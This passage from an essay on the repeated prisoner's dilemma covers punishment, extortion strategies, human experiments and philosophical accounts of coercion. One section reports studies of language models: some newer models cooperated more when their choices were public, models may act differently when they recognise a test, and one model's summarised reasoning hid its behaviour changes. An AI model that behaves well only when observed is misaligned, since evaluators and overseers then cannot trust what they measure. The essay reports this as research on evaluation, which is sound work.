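(The rest used other strategies.) AllC is rare in every row. In the last row, AllC, grim trigger and tit-for-tat add up to 73%, and AllC makes up 8 percentage points of that. So if someone from that group never defected against a cooperative partner, the chance that they were using AllC would be at most about one in nine. This is why it is usually right to guess that a person who cooperates steadily would punish a defection.

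AllC's share isn't always this small. In an experiment with 48 people, a δ of 7/8 and payoffs that strongly favoured cooperation, the statistical method put it at 24%. Few of them defected, so the data contained fewer of the informative rounds, and some of the 24% may be punishers who never had to punish.

Even a perfect estimate of someone's strategy would not reveal their motive. A grim trigger player may be someone like Ben, who wants to deter defection, or someone who feels that defectors deserve punishment. Ben would even play AllC against a punisher. The estimates do show that few people would keep cooperating with a persistent defector, as Ada would.

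### Does generosity predict cooperation?

If unselfish people cooperate because they care about the other player, they should also be generous where nobody can reward or punish them. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) tested this with 278 people, mostly students from the Boston area.

Each person first played about eleven repeated games with different partners. Cooperating meant giving up 2 units so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session, and 30 units were worth a dollar. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. To simulate mistakes, the computer reversed one move in eight, so everyone sooner or later saw what looked like a defection. Afterwards each person played a dictator game, in which they divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who had no say in the split and had not played in the repeated games. Overall,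 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

When cooperating gave the partner only 3 units, always defecting was the only equilibrium. In those sessions, people who gave in the dictator game cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often than people who gave nothing. In the sessions with larger benefits, where equilibria with some cooperation existed, the estimated difference was 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. In these sessions, people who gave nothing were if anything less likely to use AllD than givers, perhaps because they had seen that cooperating earned more.

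So generosity seems to matter once cooperating is no longer in a player's self-interest. The probes lead us to expect this, because Ada and Ben differ only where cooperation isn't the best response. But the evidence isn't strong. Only 72 people, in three sessions, played the game without a cooperative equilibrium. Givers and non-givers there did not clearly differ in how often they opened with cooperation unless the analysis controlled for characteristics such as age and gender. The difference between the two kinds of session was also clear only with those controls.

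Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to earn more in the long run. But the lack of a correlation between giving and cooperation in the games with larger benefits shows only that generosity isn't needed to explain the cooperation, which is a weaker claim. When cooperating earns more, generous and selfish people both have a reason to do it, so we would expect giving to predict very little even if half the cooperators were acting out of kindness.

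Their survey gives more direct support. Participants said how likely they were to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, and how far each of four reasons explained their choice: earning the most points in the long run, helping the other player, doing what felt morally right, and not upsetting the other player. In every version of the game, a large majority gave more weight to earning points than to any other reason. People may misremember their reasons, but those who want to look good would be more likely to exaggerate their concern for others than their interest in points.

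Dreber and colleagues also tested a model in which players dislike unequal outcomes, whether they end up ahead or behind, but it did no better than self-interest. In the version without a cooperative equilibrium, AllD is the best strategy under this model too, so it can't explain why some people kept cooperating. In the other versions, it undervalues the patient strategies that many people used.

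The study also shows how little a player can lose by using AllC when most co-players are cooperative. Given the strategies people used, AllC would have earned about 28.1 units in the version with the largest benefit, while a player who defected only after two defections in a row would have earned 29.7, a difference of about five cents. In the version with the smallest benefit, AllC would have lost 1.3 units, while tit-for-tat would have gained 2.4. Only 6% of people used AllC in the largest-benefit version, and the estimate for the smallest-benefit version was zero.

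### Removing a punishment the player is used to

The probes rely on the player staying otherwise the same when the punishment is removed. But a long time under threat may have changed how the player thinks about cooperating, or about the other people who cooperate.

Suppose that two groups play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. The first group begins with a fine that makes defection unprofitable, and 95% of its members cooperate. The organisers then drop the fine. The second group never has one, and 40% of its members cooperate. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

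If cooperation in the first group falls to 40%, most members never had a motive to cooperate other than the fine. If it falls to 20%, the fine has also made some people unwilling to cooperate without it who otherwise would have. The first group's record alone can't distinguish the two cases, because cooperation falls sharply in both. Only the group that never had a fine shows how much cooperation to expect without one.

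In three experiments, Mulder, van Dijk, De Cremer and Wilke (*Undermining Trust and Cooperation*, 2006) introduced a sanction on defection, removed it, and compared the participants with others who had never had one. Those who had experienced the sanction trusted the rest of their group less afterwards, and were less inclined to believe that the others cooperated from an inner motive. Where trust had initially been high, the sanction also reduced later cooperation.

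So observers seem to credit other people's cooperation at least partly to the sanction, and this can lower cooperation without making anybody more selfish. Cleo cooperates with people she expects to cooperate. If she decides that the others were only avoiding a fine, she will expect them to defect once it is gone and will defect herself. She is still willing to return cooperation, so a partner who visibly cooperated could get her to cooperate again. Someone who has come to see cooperation as a financial calculation, and no longer as a decent thing to do, would look the same as Cleo in the first round after the fine ends but would not recover so easily.

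Lower trust needn't mean that the sanction did any damage, either. An observer might think that half the population resembles Ada and half resembles Ben. Under a sufficient fine, both kinds cooperate, so seeing somebody cooperate should leave the observer's estimate at one half. Without a fine, only the Adas cooperate, so the observer learns who they are. After ten rounds of cooperation, the observer will therefore trust a partner much more if there was no fine, even though the fine makes nobody less trustworthy. To separate lost trust from trust that never had a chance to grow, we also need to measure trust before the fine begins.

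In repeated games, punishment can remain possible but no longer deter defection. Fréchette and Yuksel kept δ at 0.75 but changed the payoffs partway through so that the threat of later defection could no longer support mutual cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation fell quickly and by a large amount. We can't tell from this fall alone whether the earlier games revealed or changed anyone's motives, but many people who had been cooperating stopped when it was no longer in their interest, whereas Ada would have continued.

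Experience in one game can also affect how people play the next. When Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled their data, they used only the games each person played before the first change in the rules, so that earlier conditions wouldn't affect the results. Dreber and colleagues found no sign that the version of the repeated game people had played affected their giving afterwards, but they cite another experiment that found a large effect. The influence might be good or bad, since a long run of successful cooperation could become a habit.

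The order of the matches therefore matters when testing a single player. If the player defects against AllC after a long match with grim trigger, the defection might reflect what the player was like all along or how the threat of punishment changed its attitude. Running the AllC match first avoids the second possibility. With several similar players, the tester can vary the order and see whether it makes a difference.

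### Testing language models

These probes are easier to run on a language model than on a person, because the model can start each match with no memory of the last. Akata and colleagues, in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), matched models with simple fixed strategies. GPT-4, a model from 2023, kept defecting against a co-player that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game. Such a model could have passed for an unconditional cooperator if its co-player had never defected.

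Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, used newer models and a version of the hidden-move probe. Instead of using fixed strategies, they had each model choose from a menu that set how many credits it and another model would receive. Each model had to pay 10 credits a round to keep running. In one case, a model with 9 credits could take 1 credit and survive, or take none so that the other model got 100. The researchers sometimes told the model that the other model would never learn of its decision, and sometimes that future partners would see a record of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 gave more to others when their choices were public, so at least part of their cooperation depended on reputation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave generously in both conditions, with little change, so on this probe it looks more like Ada than Ben.

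The inference assumes, as Perrault and Wilder acknowledge, that making choices public changes only what the model stands to gain by cooperating. But a model might take the mention of a public record as a hint about how the tester wants it to behave. They also warn that current models change their behaviour a lot when the framing changes, so these results may not carry over to other settings. Fable's generosity had limits even here, since it was more willing to let another model shut down if the prompt said that model spent its spare credits on video games.

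Asking the models for their reasons would not have been a good substitute. Perrault and Wilder checked whether the models mentioned reputation when public records changed their choices. GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, usually did. They had only summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and some of its changes in behaviour barely showed up in them.

Cecilia Tilli is more sceptical of such experiments. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that we would learn little from more prisoner's dilemma tests about how advanced AI agents will behave in the real world. The games are very simple, and models have probably read about them in training. Small wording changes can alter the results, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. She adds that current agents aren't very strategic, so they may cooperate out of incompetence.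 She would rather test specific properties across many settings, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that leave it worse off, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it follows norms only to avoid the consequences of breaking them.

Tilli's point about incompetence has weakened since the 2024 research she cites for it, because two of Perrault and Wilder's three models adjusted their choices to protect their reputations. Her points about wording and recognising tests still stand, and are strongest against conclusions drawn from a single match with one co-player. A set of probes that changes one incentive at a time is closer to what she recommends, since she wants to measure, among other things, whether an agent cooperates only under threat.

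Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) offer test questions for 28 such tendencies, including cooperativeness, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, but have not yet used them to score any model. Their cooperativeness scale runs from −3 to +3. The best score is 0, for an agent that cooperates when this serves its stated objective and declines when it doesn't. A drone that won't synchronise with others to lift a beam none of them could lift alone scores at the negative end. An agent that misses a bonus by giving up its best shift because a colleague would like it scores above 0. An agent that opens the airlock of a secure laboratory because someone asked for help scores +3.

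If the objective is to earn points, Ben scores 0 on this scale and Ada scores above 0, because she cooperates with AllC and AllD even though defecting would earn her more. Ranking them by forgone payoff would reverse the order. Against grim trigger, they score the same on both measures. If the objective is the highest joint payoff, Ben falls short because he defects on AllC and AllD.

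## Check what the punisher demands

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat cooperate for as long as the player does, so both sides earn 3 a round. Another co-player might defect in some rounds itself and still punish the player for any defection. If the punishment is severe enough, the player does best to keep cooperating anyway. It then cooperates 100% of the time but earns much less than 3 a round.

### A punisher that takes every other round

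Suppose the co-player alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation, but defects forever if the player ever defects. A player who always cooperates then earns 3, 0, 3, 0, and so on, or 3/(1 + δ) per round. The co-player earns 3, 5, 3, 5, and so on, or (3 + 5δ)/(1 + δ) per round. At δ = 0.9, the player gets about 1.58 per round and the co-player about 3.95.

To see whether the player could do better by defecting, take a round in which the co-player cooperates. As with grim trigger, defecting is worth 5 − 4δ per round from then on. Obeying is at least as good when

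3/(1 + δ) ≥ 5 − 4δ

which simplifies to 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, so δ must be at least (1 + √33)/8, or about 0.84.

In a round when the co-player defects, the player has less to gain by defecting. Defecting would earn it 1 a round from then on, while obeying is worth 3δ/(1 + δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2. So AllC is a best response to this co-player when δ is at least 0.84. At δ = 0.9, defecting immediately earns 1.4 a round, and never defecting earns 1.58. Cooperating for a while before defecting can earn more than 1.4, but always less than 1.58.

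Greedier demands work only on more patient players. The table lists some repeating patterns, each backed by the same threat of permanent defection. The payoffs are undiscounted averages over a long match.

| Co-player's pattern | Lowest δ at which AllC is a best response | Player's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| C C D | 0.74 | 2 | 3.67 |
| C D | 0.84 | 1.5 | 4 |
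| C D C D D | 0.94 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

Against the alternating co-player at δ = 0.9, Ada, who cooperates with everybody, and Ben, who wants only points, would both cooperate in every round. Cleo, who plays tit-for-tat, would answer the defection in round two by defecting in round three, which would set off the permanent punishment and leave her with about 1.36 points a round. If we judged them by their moves, Ben would look more cooperative than Cleo, even though he is selfish and she reciprocates.

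### How unequal the bargain can be

Game theorists knew by the 1950s that repeated games allow a wide range of equilibrium outcomes. They call this result the folk theorem because it circulated before anyone published it. If two players are patient, any feasible pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome as long as each player gets more than its security level. A pair is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the four outcomes in the payoff table. A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, which is 1 here because a player who always defects never gets less.

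Like the alternating example, the proof uses a sequence of moves that produces the desired averages, and both players defect for ever if either departs from it. A player who departs gains a limited amount once. If the sequence gave that player ε more than 1 in every round, the player then loses a total of δε/(1 − δ), which exceeds any fixed gain when δ is close enough to 1. The threat is believable because once both players are defecting for ever, neither can gain by changing alone.

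If a bargain has the player cooperate in every round and the co-player cooperate in a fraction f of them, the player averages 3f and the co-player averages 5 − 2f. The player needs to average more than 1, so f must be above 1/3, and the co-player can average up to about 4.33. A player who always cooperates under such a bargain can therefore average anything from just above 1 to 3.

These bargains are equilibria only if the player would also punish a co-player who took more than the agreed amount. AllC never punishes, so a co-player who knew it was facing AllC would do better to defect in every round and earn 5. A player who makes the same moves as AllC, but would respond to an extra defection by defecting forever, holds the co-player to the bargain.

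Equal splits have no special status in the theorem. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) point out in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that one player earns more than the other in most of these equilibria. The theorem also doesn't predict which bargain two players will reach, so we can't use it to work out how often players reach unequal ones.

### Extortion with a one-round memory

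The alternating co-player is easy to spot and never forgives. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a subtler way to enforce an unequal split. Their extortionate strategies cooperate with a probability that depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Over a long match, a co-player using one is guaranteed a fixed multiple of the player's gain, where a gain is the average payoff minus 1.

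Here is the strategy for a co-player who wants three times the player's gain.

| Previous round | Co-player's gain | Player's gain | Co-player's gain minus 3 × player's | Chance that the co-player cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
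| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column starts from the co-player's own previous move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and then adds 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. So the co-player becomes less likely to cooperate when it has fallen behind its target, and more likely when it has got ahead. (Dividing by any number from 13 upwards would also work.)

This fixes the split because the co-player's chance of cooperating always stays between 0 and 1. Over a long match, its rises and falls must nearly cancel, so its average change per round approaches zero. The expected change after each round is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column, so the average of that column must approach zero too. The co-player's average gain is therefore three times the player's. This holds whatever strategy the player uses, and Press and Dyson also prove that remembering more of the match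 wouldn't help.

Against AllC, only the first and third rows of the table occur. If c is the share of rounds in which the co-player cooperates, then

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c)

and c is 7/11. The player earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91 a round. The co-player earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Their gains are 10/11 and 30/11.

The player can raise its own gain only by raising the co-player's by three times as much. Press and Dyson show that both gains are highest when the player always cooperates, so AllC is a best response. A player who always defects gets 1. Tit-for-tat also gets 1 in the long run, because eventually both players defect in the same round and neither cooperates again.

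Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with a factor of one. It makes the two players' gains equal, and for patient players it is a partner strategy, which rewards cooperation with an equal split. With a factor of five, the player gets 1.59 and the co-player gets 3.94, almost the same as under the alternating demand at δ = 0.9. As the factor grows, the co-player's best payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and the player's approaches 1. This is the limit we found from the folk theorem, where the player no longer has a reason to cooperate.

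The factor is exact only for long matches without discounting. At δ = 0.9, if this co-player opens by defecting, AllC is still a best response, but only barely. The player earns about 1.51 a round and the co-player 3.99, so the player gets even less than the factor of three would give.

A player may still have a reason to refuse. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Defecting lowers the player's own payoff but lowers the extortioner's by more, and the extortioner may respond by asking for less. This can work only if the extortioner adjusts its strategy to what the player does. If its strategy is fixed, the player loses points for nothing. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies, which hold out until an extortioner that is learning to raise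 its own payoff concedes a fair split.

### Do people give in?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this with 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program for payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The experimenters didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

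Two of the four programs were extortioners. The strong one took three times the student's gain and the mild one took one and a half times. The other two were generous. They always returned cooperation and sometimes forgave a defection. A student who always cooperated with a generous program would earn 3 a round (in the units used here), the same as the program. A student who defected would finish ahead of the program but earn less than 3. AllC was therefore the best response to all four.

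| Program | Rounds in which students cooperated | Students' payoff | Program's payoff | Payoff for AllC in a long match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 30% | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| Mild extortion | 40% | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.54 |
| Mild generosity | 65% | 2.60 | 2.35 | 3 |
| Strong generosity | 70% | 2.80 | 2.37 | 3 |

The extortioners earned more than the students they played. But they earned less than the generous programs did, because most students didn't give in. None of the 30 students who met an extortioner cooperated in more than 39 of the 60 rounds, while five of the 30 who met a generous program cooperated in all 60. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, and only four cooperated every time. Most of those four had noticed that the other player was more selfish, but all four said afterwards that they had wanted to establish mutual cooperation,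 so even they may have been inviting it rather than giving in.

Students cooperated less than half as often with the strong extortioner as with the strongly generous program, but weak incentives don't explain the difference. Cooperating in an extra tenth of the rounds earned them about 1.1 cents more per round against the extortioner and only 0.6 cents more against the generous program. For each cent students gave up by not cooperating, the extortioner lost about 2.6 cents, so Hilbe and colleagues regard withholding cooperation as a form of costly punishment. More than half of the participants said concern for equality had affected their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) reanalyses the data and also questions whether people were simply learning to earn more.

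The students may not have worked out that the split was unfair, though. Across all four programs, they cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who copies the other player's last move will cooperate less with an extortioner simply because extortioners defect more. Much of the apparent punishment could therefore be ordinary reciprocity, like Cleo's.

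People do give in under some conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, ran a similar experiment with 256 students, using the strong extortioner and the strongly generous program. They varied whether matches lasted 60 or 500 rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more than the extortioner, by a larger margin in the longer matches. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same.

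The result reversed when students played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. The extortioner averaged 2.94 a round and the generous program 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. In the final 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to learn how a randomising opponent behaves. They leave open another possibility, that people may assume a program won't change its strategy and so see no point in holding out for a better deal. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but people's refusal to cooperate on bad terms seems to depend on who they think they are playing against.

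People, unlike programs, get tired and change their minds, so they may not extort each other the way programs can. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired students for 49 rounds. In ordinary games they found generous players but no clear extortioners, and people cooperated 55% of the time. When players could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner, cooperation fell to 35%, and some players behaved much like extortioners. Their partners often defected in response, but these players didn't become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players had, so extortion was worthwhile only because of the bonus.

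Extortion can also be profitable without a bonus if one side has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players could replace a partner they were unhappy with. Of 29 players with this power, the researchers classified 13 as extortioners. These 13 cooperated in 37% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1. The powerful players who didn't extort earned 22.1.

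D'Arcangelo and colleagues found that extortion also depends on how much the victim knows about the extortioner's past moves. They used a related game in which only one of the two players can profit from extortion, and the other does best to cooperate as long as the first cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Participants changed partners every round. When the vulnerable players could see how often a partner had cooperated in the past, 10 of the 29 potential extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. When they could see only the partner's last move, none of the 27 did. Victims can't tell from a single move whether a partner is keeping to an unequal bargain or has stopped cooperating altogether, so an extortioner needs victims who can check its record.

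### Scoring the split

An AllC player gets the same scores for its moves and forgone payoff whether the punisher's terms are equal or harsh. The last column below shows the difference by dividing the player's gain over its security level of 1 by the two players' combined gains. The figures for the extortioner are long-run averages, and the others are for δ = 0.9.

| Co-player | Player's cooperative moves | Forgone payoff | Joint payoff | Player's share of the gains |
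|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| Factor-three extortioner | 100% | 0 | 5.64 | 25% |
| Alternating punisher | 100% | 0 | 5.53 | 16% |

The joint payoff falls by only 8% between the first and last rows, although the player's own payoff falls by nearly half.

Kosoy's coefficient measures how much the player did for the co-player out of what was possible. At δ = 0.9, AllC scores 0.58 against grim trigger and 0.85 against the alternating punisher. The second score is higher because the alternating punisher takes most of what the player could give it. The higher score accurately describes the co-player's payoff, but it would be strange to call the relationship more cooperative for that reason.

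We should report the player's share of the gains separately, alongside the score for the player's moves, because it shows what kind of arrangement the player's cooperation was supporting. A low share shouldn't count against the player, who didn't choose the terms, and it doesn't settle whether those terms were also coercive. Equal shares are a natural standard here because the two players have the same options and payoffs. Where one player contributes more or has a better alternative, we would have to argue for a different standard.

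The split also affects how we should interpret a defection. Cleo would cooperate with grim trigger forever, but she stops cooperating with the alternating punisher after two rounds. If we count only her moves, she looks much less cooperative in the second match, though the only difference is that her co-player exploits her. Before we rate a player as less cooperative for refusing a bargain, we should check whether it would have accepted an equal one.

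Refusing an extortioner's demands can benefit other people too. If the students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have earned up to 3.73 a round and the generous programs 3. Because many students didn't cooperate fully, extortion earned less than generosity. AllC players do nothing to deter extortioners or outright defectors.

An observer can calculate the split from the moves alone, without knowing what the punisher had threatened to do. But a short record may be misleading, because the factor-three extortioner cooperates again 85% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, so its first defection could easily pass for a mistake. Proving that a co-player is using one of Press and Dyson's strategies is even harder. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2024) explains that the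 definition requires an exact algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating, and that probabilities estimated from a limited number of rounds will rarely satisfy it. Scoring the split, however, requires only the two players' payoffs over enough rounds for chance to even out.

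## Decide whether the threat is coercion

Whether the punisher coerced the player depends on what happens if the player refuses, not on whether the split is fair. A robber will hurt you for refusing even if he wants only half of your money, whereas you can refuse a shopkeeper's steep price and leave no worse off than you came.

Three kinds of punisher cover the main cases, and all of them make AllC a best response at δ = 0.9.

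- Tit-for-tat and grim trigger cooperate until the player defects, and then stop.
- The alternating punisher defects in every other round itself, and defects for ever if the player ever does.
- The fining punisher always cooperates, but takes 6 points from the player each time the player defects.

The table gives the player's average payoff over a long match, so that whatever a defector gains in the first round drops out.

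| Co-player | Player always cooperates | Player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 3 | 1 |
| Alternating punisher | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fining punisher | 3 | −1 |

A co-player who fines the player can hold it below its security level of 1, which a co-player who only withdraws cooperation can't do. Fines can therefore also enforce worse terms. Suppose the fining punisher starts defecting in every round but keeps fining the player for defecting. The player now earns 0 by cooperating and 1 − 6 = −5 by defecting, so AllC is still its best response, even though it would earn 1 if both defected and there were no fine.

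### Threats, offers and baselines

Much of the modern debate about coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who analysed it in terms of conditional threats. Threats and offers have the same form, since both tell someone what will follow if they do or don't do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". We can tell threats from offers by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline, such as what would normally happen. A threat would leave a person who refuses worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. People who refuse a robber get hurt, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their money. People who turn down a travel agent's offer of a free holiday go without one, as they normally would.

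For the three punishers, we can compare what a defector gets with two possible baselines.

| Co-player | Baseline: both always defect (1) | Baseline: both always cooperate (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | Offer | Threat |
| Alternating punisher | Offer | Threat |
| Fining punisher | Threat | Threat |

A player using grim trigger is offering conditional cooperation if the two players would otherwise have defected on each other, but is threatening to withdraw cooperation if they would otherwise have cooperated. The fine, unlike grim trigger, is a threat in both cases.

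*Coercive Offers* (Stevens, 1988) separates a proposal's effect on the value of complying from its effect on the value of refusing. An offer raises the value of complying and leaves the value of refusing unchanged. A threat lowers the value of refusing and leaves the value of complying unchanged. A "throffer" raises the value of complying and lowers the value of refusing.

If the co-player would otherwise have defected in every round, cooperating would have earned the player 0 and defecting 1. Switching to grim trigger raises the payoff for cooperating to 3 and leaves the payoff for defecting at 1, so it is an offer. Switching to the fining punisher also raises the payoff for cooperating to 3 but lowers the payoff for defecting to −1, so it is a throffer. If the co-player would otherwise have cooperated in every round, cooperating would have earned 3 and defecting 5. Grim trigger then leaves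 the payoff for cooperating at 3 but lowers the payoff for defecting to 1, so it is a threat. The alternating punisher lowers the payoffs to 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. This is clearly the worst change for the player, but it fits none of Stevens's three definitions.

Whether the threat is coercion depends largely on what would otherwise have happened, which the payoff table doesn't show. Nozick took this baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. In the pooled experiments on repeated games, about three in four experienced players would open with cooperation at δ = 0.9, which suggests equal cooperation as the baseline. In a population of defectors, the baseline would be mutual defection. The same grim trigger player would then be making a threat in the first population and an offer in the second.

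Nozick also considered a slave owner who beats his slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with what the slave expects, this is an offer, yet the slave seems to act under threat. Nozick answered that the "normal" course of events can mean either what is expected or what morality requires, and that when the two differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers.

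Critics object to giving preferences this role, because people would prefer all sorts of things. A customer would like free electricity, but a company that cuts off people who don't pay isn't coercing them. A player would likewise prefer a co-player that always cooperated, since the player could then earn 5 a round by defecting. Nozick can reply that he lets the recipient choose only between the predicted course of events and the morally required one, and free electricity is neither.

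Tit-for-tat may be better understood by comparing it to the electricity company. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Nozick compares the threatened consequence of an action with its normal consequence. When someone stops paying, the supplier normally stops supplying. When someone defects on a partner, the partner normally stops cooperating, even among people who usually cooperate. On this reading, tit-for-tat threatens only the normal consequence. Grim trigger is harsher than normal, like a company that would never reconnect a customer who missed one bill, so the case for calling it a threat is stronger.

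### What the player knows and why it complies

In Nozick's account, a threat counts as coercion only if the person making it communicates it and the recipient finds it credible and complies at least partly to avoid the threatened consequence.

Whether a player is coerced depends on why they cooperate, so two players can make the same moves and only one of them be coerced. Ben wants only points and cooperates because the punisher fines defectors, so he is coerced. Ada isn't, because she would have cooperated anyway and gives the fine no thought. A player with mixed motives counts as coerced if the fine was any part of their reason, even if kindness alone would have been enough.

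The communication condition is hard to apply to repeated games, where players often can't talk. A silent grim trigger player has issued no threat, and a co-player who guesses what it would do may simply be prudent. But silence can't be a complete defence, or any player could avoid the charge of coercion by relying on its reputation instead of stating a threat. It is more useful to ask whether the punisher chose its strategy to influence the other player. But a bluff can also be coercive. An AllC player who falsely announces that it will punish defection coerces anyone who believes it. If it had said nothing, a player who cooperated out of fear would have been mistaken but not coerced.

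Nozick also distinguishes threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. The statement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote. It is a warning if the factory wouldn't be worth running with a union and the employer only wants the workers to know this. The hard case is when the employer would close for that reason but makes the announcement to influence the vote.

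Tit-for-tat is close to that hard case. After a defection, a co-player has some reason to expect another, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 points, while defecting earns 1. So a co-player that says "if you stop cooperating, I'll stop" can be honestly describing how it would protect itself. The same can be true of grim trigger for the first few rounds after a defection. But self-protection no longer explains why grim trigger is still defecting once the player has gone back to cooperating for fifty rounds. And a punisher that gives up its own points to impose a fine gains only deterrence.

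### What the player is entitled to

Alan Wertheimer defined coercion partly in moral terms in a 1987 book that became the standard starting point for later work. He held that a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable choice except to give in.

By the first test, tit-for-tat doesn't coerce, because a player who has just defected has no obvious right to its co-player's help in the next round. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia article (Kiener, in *Coercion*) gives a similar example from work. An employer who says "do your job or I'll fire you" isn't coercing anyone, but one who threatens to fire a worker for refusing sex is. The two cases differ in what the employer may properly ask for and what the worker is owed.

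*Are Markets Coercive?* gives another reason to doubt that withholding help is coercion in itself. It argues against the economist Robert Hale's claim that property is coercive because owners can exclude others from using it. By the same logic, somebody who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it. Refusing a kidney isn't exactly like punishing defection, because the person who keeps a kidney usually isn't trying to change the patient's behaviour, whereas a punisher may well be. But the example shows that anyone who thinks a player is owed cooperation has to explain why.

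A doctor who stops treating a patient after an insult responds to bad behaviour by withdrawing help, as a grim trigger player does, but the patient had a right to that help. If the co-player had promised to cooperate no matter what, playing grim trigger would mean threatening to break that promise.

The size of the punishment may matter too. Tit-for-tat takes about as much from a defector as the defection took from it, while grim trigger, at δ = 0.9, takes at least six times as much. Grim trigger's punishment is out of proportion, but it doesn't follow that the player has a right to more. People may end a friendship over one betrayal, and we might call them unforgiving without thinking they had coerced anybody.

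The alternating punisher is harder to classify. Its terms are better for the player than mutual defection but worse than an equal split. *Coercion and coercive offers (2026)*, another course handout, describes Wertheimer's view of a case with the same structure, in which a passer-by will rescue a drowning man only for ten thousand dollars. This is an offer when compared with drowning, but a threat when compared with the free rescue the man may be entitled to. Wertheimer thinks we can reasonably call such offers coercive when we judge them by what the person should have had.

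Whether the alternating punisher coerces depends on whether the player is entitled to equal terms. Strangers who owe each other nothing may bargain for unequal terms. Stevens rejects Frankfurt's general account of threats but agrees with him that a supplier who raises the price is usually just making a worse offer. If the partners had agreed to share equally, however, a sudden demand for every other round would threaten something the player already had a claim to.

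David Zimmerman, another philosopher, would also consider how the player came to have no better option. If an employer offers starvation wages on an island, that may be mere exploitation. If the employer also stops the islanders from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. The repeated game leaves out this history because it gives the player only one possible partner. In a market, an alternating punisher would be open to Zimmerman's charge of coercion if it drove off everyone else willing to deal with the player, but not if it merely happened to be the only partner available.

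The fining punisher passes Wertheimer's first test most easily. It takes away points that the player could have kept by not dealing with it, and a private individual normally has no right to do that. A court may have that right, as may a partner whose contract with the player provides for the fine.

### Pressure and the best response

A threat can make cooperation a player's best response without meeting Wertheimer's second test for coercion, which is that the player has no reasonable choice. If the fine were 2.1 points instead of 6, defecting would earn 2.9 points a round and cooperating would earn 3, so the fine would still deter a selfish player. But we would hardly say that the player had no reasonable choice when defecting would have lost them only a tenth of a point a round.

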